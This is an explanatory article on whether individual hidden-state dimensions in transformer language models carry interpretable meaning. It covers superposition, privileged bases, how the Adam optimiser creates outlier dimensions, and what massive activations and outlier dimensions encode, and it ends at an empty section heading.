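# Do single hidden-state dimensions in transformers carry interpretable meaning?

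## What is a hidden-state dimension, and what would it mean for one to carry a concept?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's chatbots and in many systems that recognise images and sounds. A transformer that handles language first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Each number is a dimension (or coordinate). In Qwen 3.5-4B, a small open language model, the list has 2,560 dimensions. Whatever the model holds about the word "Paris" at that layer, such as that it is a city and a capital, must be encoded in these numbers.

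Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a hidden state stand for. Most came to believe that a single number rarely stands for anything, and that concepts lie in combinations of many numbers. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) disagree in *The Signs Were Always There*. They hold that a dimension's sign carries content and its size carries strength. Their method, Bag of Dims, recognises a concept by counting how many dimensions in a chosen set have the expected sign. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "carries" means.

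### One token's path through the model

Suppose a hidden state were a list of only four numbers. For the token "Paris", the model first looks up an embedding, a starting list that is the same wherever the token appears. A layer then changes the list in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each step adds its output to the existing list rather than overwriting it.

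| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Paris" | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention adds | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| MLP adds | 0.6 | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hidden state after the layer | 1.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In symbols, the state after layer *i* is r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. Qwen 3.5-4B repeats the process over 32 layers. (Real models also rescale the state before each step, which the toy leaves out.)

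At the end, the unembedding matrix, or LM head, turns the final state into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It has a row of weights for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the state by the matching weight in that token's row and adds up the results. If the row for "is" were (0.5, −1.0, 0.0, 2.0), its logit would be 0.65 + 2.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.45. A higher logit makes the model more likely to produce "is" next.

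In the last line of the table, dimension 2 is −2.0. Dimension 4 is only slightly negative, and would have stayed positive if the MLP had added nothing to it. A reader who records only the signs, (+, −, −, −), loses this difference.

### Dimensions, neurons and directions

In a transformer, a neuron is different from a hidden-state dimension, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes the result through a nonlinearity, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

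In the toy model, the state after attention is (0.7, −0.7, −0.6, 0.1). A neuron with input weights (1, −1, −1, 0) computes 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.0, which is positive and so passes through unchanged. If its fixed output vector is (0.3, −0.65, 0.05, −0.1), the neuron adds (0.6, −1.3, 0.1, −0.2) to the state, which changes all four dimensions and accounts for the whole MLP line of the table. In a real model, thousands of neurons add to every dimension, and so does attention. A dimension is therefore more like a running total than a detector, and evidence that neurons are interpretable does not automatically apply to dimensions.

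A direction is more general still, since it can be any set of weights for summing the dimensions. With weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the final toy state gives 0.65 + 1.0 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 1.35. Dimension 1 is the direction with weights (1, 0, 0, 0). The four single-dimension directions form the standard basis, the axes in which the model happens to store its numbers.

### Why most of the field reads directions

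Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection, so knowing that one is active tells you rather little about the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

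The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that a person could recognise. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature picks up traces of others. But if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, interference is rare and the network can filter out most of it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features are sparse, the network learns to keep all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

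If one spoke of that pentagon points along the first axis, the five features, each switched on alone, give the first dimension values of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A positive value could mean any of three features, and a negative value either of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes such a coordinate as cutting across several meaningful directions. The signs of the two dimensions together give four of the five features a pattern of their own, while the fifth has a value of exactly zero in the second dimension.

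The same thing happens in larger toy networks. Nalagatla and colleagues trained networks of this type that stored 16 or 17 features in five dimensions, or 41 to 46 in twenty. Matching the signs of all the dimensions at once identified 88–100% of the stored features, exactly as many as measuring along each feature's own direction did. Superposition is therefore a serious problem when reading a single dimension, but much less so when reading many signs together. Rebuilding the input from signs alone kept only 44–70% of the variance that the full state explained, since signs show which features are present better than how strong they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, argues that a feature in superposition is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference, which depends on the kind of decoder allowed.

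Superposition remains a hypothesis about real models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls it "one hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity. Polysemanticity can also arise when no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

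Researchers have looked for directions mainly with two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It learns one weight per dimension and uses the weighted sum to predict whether, for instance, a token names a country. The weights define a direction for a concept the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features.

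Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons for the move away from neurons. Representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to be spread over many neurons. There was also a theoretical reason to doubt that single dimensions of the residual stream carry features. A neuron's nonlinearity acts on that neuron alone, which gives the neuron axes a special status. Individual residual dimensions have no such nonlinearity, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, concluded there was no reason to expect features to line up with them, apart from quirks of the training process.

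The consensus that neurons are polysemantic has recently weakened. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still started from the premise that neurons are polysemantic and that models use superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples in vision models, and that most neurons in current language models have one main job. But this argument is about neurons, and there was always more theoretical reason to expect neurons to be readable than hidden-state dimensions.

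### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Take the concept "country", and suppose someone reports that a model's hidden state "encodes" it. They could mean at least four things.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded from the whole state. A probe settles this if the researcher scores it on words left out of its training. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nalagatla and colleagues trained probes for 175 concepts on Qwen 3.5-4B and got a mean AUC of 0.996 from 100 examples per concept, and 0.999 from 2,000. These scores are high partly because the negatives were easy. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe trained only to tell politicians' names from random tokens, which may have learned "person" instead of "politician". When the Qwen test used neighbouring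 concepts as negatives, such as foods for animals, the mean AUC fell to 0.977, which is still very good. Few researchers would dispute that whole states hold this sort of information, but decoding a concept from the whole state doesn't show whether any single dimension carries it.

A stronger claim is that one dimension is enough to carry a concept. To test this, a researcher searches all the dimensions for the one that best separates, for example, country names from other words. But among 2,560 dimensions, some will separate any random set of words fairly well by luck, so Nalagatla and colleagues compare concepts with random sets of words. They score a dimension by how well its sign splits a set of words from the rest of the vocabulary, where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect. Averaged over concepts, the best dimension scores between 0.85 and 0.88 on their four language models. For random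 sets of 50 words, the best dimension rarely scores above 0.63–0.65, so luck doesn't explain the result.

A score of 0.87 also falls far short of showing that a dimension means "country". A dimension would get that score if it were positive for 90% of country names and 16% of all other tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with 50 country names, it would be positive for 45 country names and about 16,000 other tokens. A positive sign would therefore make a token more likely to be a country name, but the token would still probably be something else. This is presumably why Bag of Dims detects concepts with sets of dimensions, even though it studies single ones.

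A further claim is that the model's own axes are special, meaning that the stored dimensions are easier to interpret than the same states described along other axes. Neither result above can establish this. A linear probe does equally well after any rotation of the state, because its weights can rotate too, and the comparison with random sets of words changes the words but not the axes. To test the claim, one can rotate the states at random, repeat the search for the best single dimension, and see whether the score drops. Theory suggests that it should not, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the stored axes in trained models do differ from random ones, so the question has to be settled by measurement.

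Last, someone might mean that the model uses the dimension's sign to produce its output. Decoding alone can't show this. In the toy example, dimension 3 could be a perfect detector of countries, negative for every country and positive for everything else, but its weight in the row for "is" was zero, so flipping its sign would leave that logit at 2.45. Flipping dimension 2 would lower the logit to −1.55, and flipping dimension 4 would raise it to 2.85.

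To show that a real model uses something inside it, an experiment has to change that thing, let the computation continue, and measure the effect on the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the causal branch of the field in these terms. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) recounts an older example from a network that classifies images of scenes, in which switching off a single unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The matching experiment for signs flips the signs of chosen dimensions and keeps their magnitudes. It needs a control that flips equally many unrelated dimensions, since any large enough disturbance will damage the output. Even a larger effect than the control's would not show that the model's own axes are special, because reversing a state along randomly chosen axes can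 also change the output.

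## Why would a single coordinate mean anything at all?

The usual training methods make the axes in which a transformer stores its hidden states measurably different from other axes, although that doesn't make them meaningful. The model's outputs don't depend on this choice of axes. If the hidden states used completely different axes, and the weights changed to match, every output would stay the same. Considering only what the model computes, and not how it was trained, the value in any one dimension would therefore be arbitrary.

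### Rotating a model without changing it

If we replace each hidden state (x, y) in a two-dimensional model with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), we rotate it by about 53 degrees, which keeps all lengths and angles the same. The state (2, −1) becomes (2, 1). A neuron with input weights (1, −1) computed 2 + 1 = 3 before the rotation, and would now compute 2 − 1 = 1. But if we rotate its weights too, they become (1.4, 0.2), and the neuron computes 2.8 + 0.2 = 3 again. The table shows the rest of the calculation, up to a logit.

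| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Neuron's input weights | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Neuron's activation | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron's output vector | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| New hidden state | (3.5, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| Unembedding row of one token | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Logit | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The nonlinearity doesn't interfere, because it acts on the activation, which is 3 in both versions. Attention also reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so the same change works there. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that a continuous range of weight settings gives exactly the same function. This makes the sign of a dimension hard to interpret. If a negative value in the second dimension meant "city" in the original model, an equally good copy of that model would have a positive value there for the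 same token.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state before each step, complicate the argument slightly. The common type, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its numbers. Rotation doesn't change this value, which is √(5/2), about 1.58, for both versions of the first state. But RMSNorm then usually multiplies each dimension by its own learned gain, and a gain that triples dimension 1 triples a different quantity after a rotation. Moving the gains into the next weight matrix solves this, since a gain of 3 followed by a weight of 2 is the same as a weight of 6. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, does this before applying its rotations.

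LayerNorm, an older type, also subtracts the mean of the numbers. The mean is 0.5 for (2, −1) and 1.5 for (2, 1), so this step depends on the axes. More precisely, it singles out the direction in which all dimensions are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But *SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to convert a LayerNorm network into an equivalent RMSNorm network and then rotate it.

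So a model could compute the same function using different axes. Training produces one of these equivalent versions, and it might favour some over others.

### How Elhage and colleagues measured the axes

If training didn't favor particular dimensions, features would point in random directions. Elhage and colleagues expected each feature to then contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d dimensions. In Qwen 3.5-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, that is about 2%. The shares would vary by chance, with the largest around 7%, so every feature would contribute more to some dimensions than others, but no single dimension would represent much of it.

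In real transformers, some dimensions do stand out. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain dimensions reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues later saw something similar in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value ever went beyond ±6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

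To avoid an arbitrary cutoff, they also computed kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared distance. Suppose a hidden state has 100 dimensions, of which 49 are 1, 49 are −1, one is 10 and one is −10. The mean is 0, the average square is 2.98 and the average fourth power is 200.98, so the kurtosis is 200.98 / 2.98², or about 22.6. If the 10 and −10 were replaced with 1 and −1, the kurtosis would be 1.

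The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a bell curve, and so do sums of such coordinates. If a model's axes were arbitrary, its hidden-state coordinates should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis far above 3 in a trained model, but almost exactly 3 after they rotated the same hidden states at random. A rotation changes only the axes, so the original axes had to be special in some way. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

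We can learn very little about signs from kurtosis, though. It is computed across the dimensions of one token, whereas a dimension's meaning depends on how its value varies from token to token. A dimension could be positive for every country name and negative for everything else even if every hidden state had a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues themselves warn that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.

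### Ruling out suspects

Layer normalisation seemed a likely cause of the extreme values, because it depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose normalisation didn't subtract the mean and had a single gain for all dimensions. It performed as well as the original, and its extreme values were, if anything, slightly more pronounced.

Another possible explanation was numerical precision. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's detail. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models avoid this by keeping large and small features in different dimensions. If so, rotating a trained model should make it perform worse. When Elhage and colleagues tried this, the loss barely changed from about 3.02. Retraining the model from a different random start changed the loss more.

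Precision might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, the layers shared one set of axes and the residual stream used another, with a rotation between them at every read and write. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so each layer worked in axes unrelated to those of the others.

Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so transformers evidently don't need privileged axes. In both, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues looked at the first model's states in the axes that its layers shared, they found extreme values about as strong as those in the ordinary model. In the second model they found only small traces of them. The privileged axes therefore depended on the layers' computation, and mostly arose when many layers used the same axes.

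That left the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. The model used Adam, which scales the change to each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by elimination and could have missed another mechanism.

### How Adam singles out axes

An optimiser works from the gradient, which tells it how quickly the model's error would rise if each weight increased. Plain gradient descent moves every weight in the opposite direction, in proportion to its gradient. Adam does the following for each weight:

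1. It updates a running average of the weight's recent gradients, m.
2. It updates a running average of their squares, v.
3. It changes the weight by −η × m / (√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages starting at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Their ratio m/√v is the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by about η, however large or small its gradient.

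Unlike Adam, gradient descent produces the same model whichever axes we use to describe the weights. Suppose two weights have gradients (3, 1) and η is 0.1. Gradient descent changes them by (−0.3, −0.1), and Adam by (−0.1, −0.1). In the rotated axes from earlier, the gradient becomes (1, 3). Gradient descent's step is then (−0.1, −0.3), which is still (−0.3, −0.1) in the original axes. Adam's step is again (−0.1, −0.1), but in the original axes this is now (−0.14, 0.02), so the second weight moves in the opposite direction.

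The difference can build up over a whole training run. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers from starting points that computed exactly the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent apart from rounding errors. These rotations were inside the heads, not in the residual stream, but Adam's scaling works the same way in both places.

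Singh also points out that Adam works the same way whatever the order or signs of the axes, since squaring a gradient removes its sign. Adam can favour the stored axes over rotated ones, but it gives no reason for dimension 17 rather than dimension 400 to hold a concept, or for "country" to be positive rather than negative. Even if single dimensions carry meaning, researchers would have to work out what each sign means separately for every model.

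Adam also seems to benefit from the stored axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well when the space of weights is randomly rotated. In the paper's 2024 preprint, rotating all of GPT-2's weights together slowed training by 16%. The models with built-in rotations trained no worse, but those rotations only changed how layers were connected, which is a much milder change than mixing all the weights.

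Researchers haven't worked out exactly why a few dimensions become so large, but one plausible explanation involves m / √v, which stays close to 1 or −1 when a weight's gradients keep the same sign, even if they are tiny. Small, consistent gradients can therefore move a weight as fast as large ones. If weights acting on the same dimension get consistent gradients in many layers, that dimension's values could grow very large. This would fit the finding that the effect needs layers with shared axes. Consistent with this explanation, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the largest weights in their models were the ones acting on outlier dimensions.

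### Training without per-weight scaling

The direct way to test the explanation is to train the same model with a different optimiser. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) did this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They measured excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which should be 0 if the axes are arbitrary. It rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients without scaling each weight's update separately. The model trained with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive, which seems fair for their model, but we can't conclude from a tiny model trained on children's stories that Adam is the only cause in large models.

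Kaul and colleagues separated the causes further with 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. They built an optimiser called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the result back. Adam still scales each coordinate separately, but these are no longer the coordinates in which the model stores its weights.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Kurtosis |
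|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (also scales each weight) | RMSNorm, one shared gain | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | RMSNorm, one shared gain | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, a gain per dimension | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 |

The comparison of Adam with OrthoAdam is the most informative. The two models predicted text almost equally well, but kurtosis fell from 140 with Adam to 3 with OrthoAdam, just because the scaling was along different axes. The last two rows show that OrthoAdam isn't enough to keep kurtosis low if the normalisation depends on the axes. All six models used a modified form of attention that lets a head attend to nothing. With ordinary attention, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 323.

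Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers don't need an axis-dependent normalisation when a model is trained with Adam, but this leaves open whether such a normalisation can cause them without Adam. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, removed normalisation layers altogether and made other changes to keep training stable. They define kurtosis differently, with a minimum of 1, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. In their 7-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, kurtosis went above 600 with normalisation and stayed below 10 without it. They attribute the most extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation and per-weight scaling.

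He et al. also kept the normalisation but changed the optimiser to SOAP, which rotates the gradients onto axes computed from the gradients themselves before applying Adam's formula. In a 125-million-parameter model, this cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and the model's predictions improved.

Developers have recently begun to train large models with Muon, an optimiser that handles each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient matrix into perpendicular components and gives them all the same strength, replacing G = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ. If the gradient rotates, so does the update, so Muon does not favour any axes. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, though developers typically train the embeddings with Adam.

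This exception matters a lot. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon when Adam still handled the embeddings, and 361 when Muon handled the embeddings too. When they returned the embeddings to Adam and used a single shared gain in the normalisation, it fell to 67. Adding to this setup a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembedding, to spread out large values, reduced it to 0.04.

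This last model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam version, and kurtosis stayed near zero when training was extended to a trillion tokens. A capable model can therefore do without outlier dimensions. But training with Muon doesn't by itself guarantee that a model has no special axes.

Changing the optimiser after pretraining seems to do little. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon for fine-tuning on eight tasks. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two. This is weak evidence because the fine-tuning changed only a small part of the weights, but it suggests that axes that became special in pretraining stay that way.

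Researchers disagree about whether these large values do anything useful. *S2D* (2026) treats their size as a preventable by-product of the optimiser. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they work with normalisation to rescale the hidden state. Normalisation divides every value by the root mean square, so one huge value makes all the others smaller. Clipping the large values during training made the models worse, and sometimes training broke down. Both papers could be partly right, because a standard transformer may use large values for rescaling, while one with a different design or optimiser doesn't need them.

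### Special axes need not carry concepts

The optimiser experiments measured how large the values in a hidden state become, not whether anyone can interpret them. Suppose one dimension is always 50, whatever the token, and the rest hold ordinary values. Kurtosis would be very high, but neither the dimension's value nor its sign would carry information about the token. Kaul and colleagues found that the same dimensions were outliers whatever text they fed in, so they hypothesise that these dimensions correspond to no meaningful feature of the input. Caples and Neuhaus, however, mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier dimensions. What outlier dimensions encode needs separate study, and they make up only a few dozen of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state.

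Concepts can also be easy to decode without lying along any axis. One small transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". Its vocabulary had 216 colours, evenly spaced over levels of red, green and blue, but the model received them only as arbitrary tokens. Linear probes could still recover the colour cube from its embeddings, including the positions of colours left out of the probes' training. Yet the state for each colour was nearly perpendicular to all 64 axes.

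In a variant of the experiment, one extra training objective moved "red" onto the first axis, and another moved everything else off it. This worked with labels on only about 0.12% of the training examples, and accuracy hardly changed. So the model could have represented red with one dimension, but nothing in ordinary training favored that.

This counts against the idea that concepts naturally line up with single dimensions, at least in a model this small. It is less of a problem for methods that read many signs together. Those methods worked well in the toy networks of Nalagatla and colleagues, but they might work equally well along any other set of axes.

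*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) looks for special directions differently, starting from the token the model is about to predict. If that token is "Paris", the reference direction is its row in the unembedding matrix. Guda removes this direction from the hidden states and sorts what remains by how much it varies between prompts. On a set of short questions, the most variable group, called D, had only about four dimensions in each of ten models of quite different widths.

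To see what these groups do, Guda scrambled them with a random rotation at every step while ten models continued 80 story openings. Scrambling D changed the first token for 64% of the prompts, and often changed the kind of response. One model began by asking for context instead of continuing the story. When Guda scrambled the next most variable group instead, the text typically stayed the same for five or six tokens and then usually continued the story differently. Scrambling a random group of 12 dimensions changed the text only after about 23 tokens.

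It isn't clear how much of this has to do with the prediction. Directions that vary a lot hold more of what distinguishes prompts, so scrambling them should do more damage regardless of the reference direction. Guda also found that the predicted token's direction is 84–87° from the main directions of variation, so removing the token's direction first can hardly change them. Guda acknowledges that the random group is not an entirely clean comparison and that nobody has tried using other tokens as the reference.

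Even if the prediction turns out to matter, this kind of privilege wouldn't help anyone interpret single dimensions. Guda's directions depend on the unembedding matrix and the hidden states, so rotating the model rotates them too. Their definition doesn't use the stored axes, and each direction may combine thousands of dimensions.

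## What do dimensions with unusually large values carry?

The few dimensions with extreme values mostly carry signals that have little to do with concepts such as "country". They look like a good place to search for meaning because they are the easiest single dimensions to find, and zeroing them in a model often severely degrades its performance.

Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. An outlier dimension holds large values for most tokens, while a massive activation is a single enormous value in one dimension at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports both in the language model LLaMA2-7B. Given a short sentence, a middle layer of the model held about 40,000 values with a median size of 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was typically around 2,500. The massive activations always appeared in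 dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

An older definition from Dettmers counts a dimension as an outlier if it has values above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of tokens. Ten dimensions met this definition, but 1415 and 2533 did not. The two phenomena can overlap in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found dimensions that were outliers at every position but most extreme at the first token.

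### Massive activations are nearly constant

Across 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B by magnitude averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the next largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. The second average is about 18 standard deviations below zero, so that value's sign practically never changes and carries no information about the text.

Almost any token can produce massive activations if it comes first in a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by starting a text with each token in the model's vocabulary. In every model, over 98% of the tokens produced massive activations in first position, but they rarely did at later positions.

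Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes one first token from another. Suppose a state has 4,096 dimensions, two with values of 2,600 and −1,500 and the rest with magnitudes around 0.2. The root mean square is about 47, so dividing by it shrinks a typical value to about 0.004. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input whether the first token is "Paris" or "the". Dividing by a positive number doesn't change signs, so a readout based on signs might still distinguish the two tokens, but the differences would be too small for the model to make much use of them.

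Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same uniformity in Qwen3-4B. Massive activations appeared abruptly at layer 7, and from that layer on, the first token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction for texts from quite different tasks.

Many models depend on these unusually large values, called massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four values of ordinary size did not lower accuracy. When they instead replaced each massive activation with its average over other texts, accuracy stayed at 68.94%, so the model's performance depended on the values being large but not on their varying with the text.

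Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) and found that some predict almost as well without the large values. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

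| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The usual explanation for the dependence is that massive activations make the first token's state easy for attention heads to pick out. Each head spreads a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Many heads then put most of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. But attention sinks can also form without such large values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes 7-billion-parameter models trained with three alternative forms of normalisation. Their largest values ranged from 92 to 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, yet they still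 had attention sinks and predicted text slightly better.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that the large values also make models more stable. A huge constant in a neuron's weighted sum keeps that sum far from zero, so small changes elsewhere in the state can't switch the neuron on or off. They zeroed the four largest values in a small GPT model, then made tiny changes to its input, chosen to do as much damage as possible. Only 2% of its predictions stayed the same, compared with 59% in the intact model and 57% after zeroing four random values. However, zeroing the largest values also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, and a model that damaged might be unstable for other reasons.

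### Outlier dimensions and common words

Outlier dimensions are better candidates for carrying information, because they are active on most tokens and their values vary more. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied two of them in BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words and has 768 dimensions. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on one task), then disabled both dimensions in every layer by zeroing 48 of its 110 million weights. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions had almost no effect.

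But disabling the same two dimensions before fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the model could evidently learn to use other dimensions instead. The large drop therefore shows that the fine-tuned model relied on these two dimensions, but not that they carried anything the others couldn't.

Unusually large values partly reflect word frequency. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of BERT's outlier values correlates with how often the token appeared in the training text. The correlation was much weaker in randomly chosen dimensions.

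In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight newer next-token prediction models on 50,000 passages and examined the last layer. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its size was among the top 1% of all values for at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions.

Zeroing the dimensions with unusually large values, called outlier dimensions, cut the accuracy of next-token predictions from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B. Zeroing equally many random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1% in any model. When Pythia-12B kept only its 36 outlier dimensions and the other 5,084 were zeroed, it predicted only 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages, and it predicted "the" for about 15,000 of them.

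In the unembedding matrix, the rows for common tokens tend to have weights that match the outlier dimensions, so these dimensions raise the logits of common tokens almost regardless of context. In Pythia-12B, they added about 5 to the logit of "the" even when the model predicted "States". The other dimensions can outweigh this increase. For example, if the outlier dimensions add 5 to the logit of "the" and 0.5 to that of "States", and the other dimensions add 3 and 9 respectively, "States" has the higher logit, 9.5 to 8.

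This pattern held in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outliers barely changed accuracy. In StableLM-12B, it reduced accuracy substantially, but the outliers favoured no particular common token. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers, the model predicted common tokens more often, not less. Macocco and colleagues suggest that this difference could be due to the type of model or how the outliers were chosen. Outliers are therefore repeatedly linked to token frequency, but their effect on predictions has to be checked in each model.

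### Large dimensions can hide the rest

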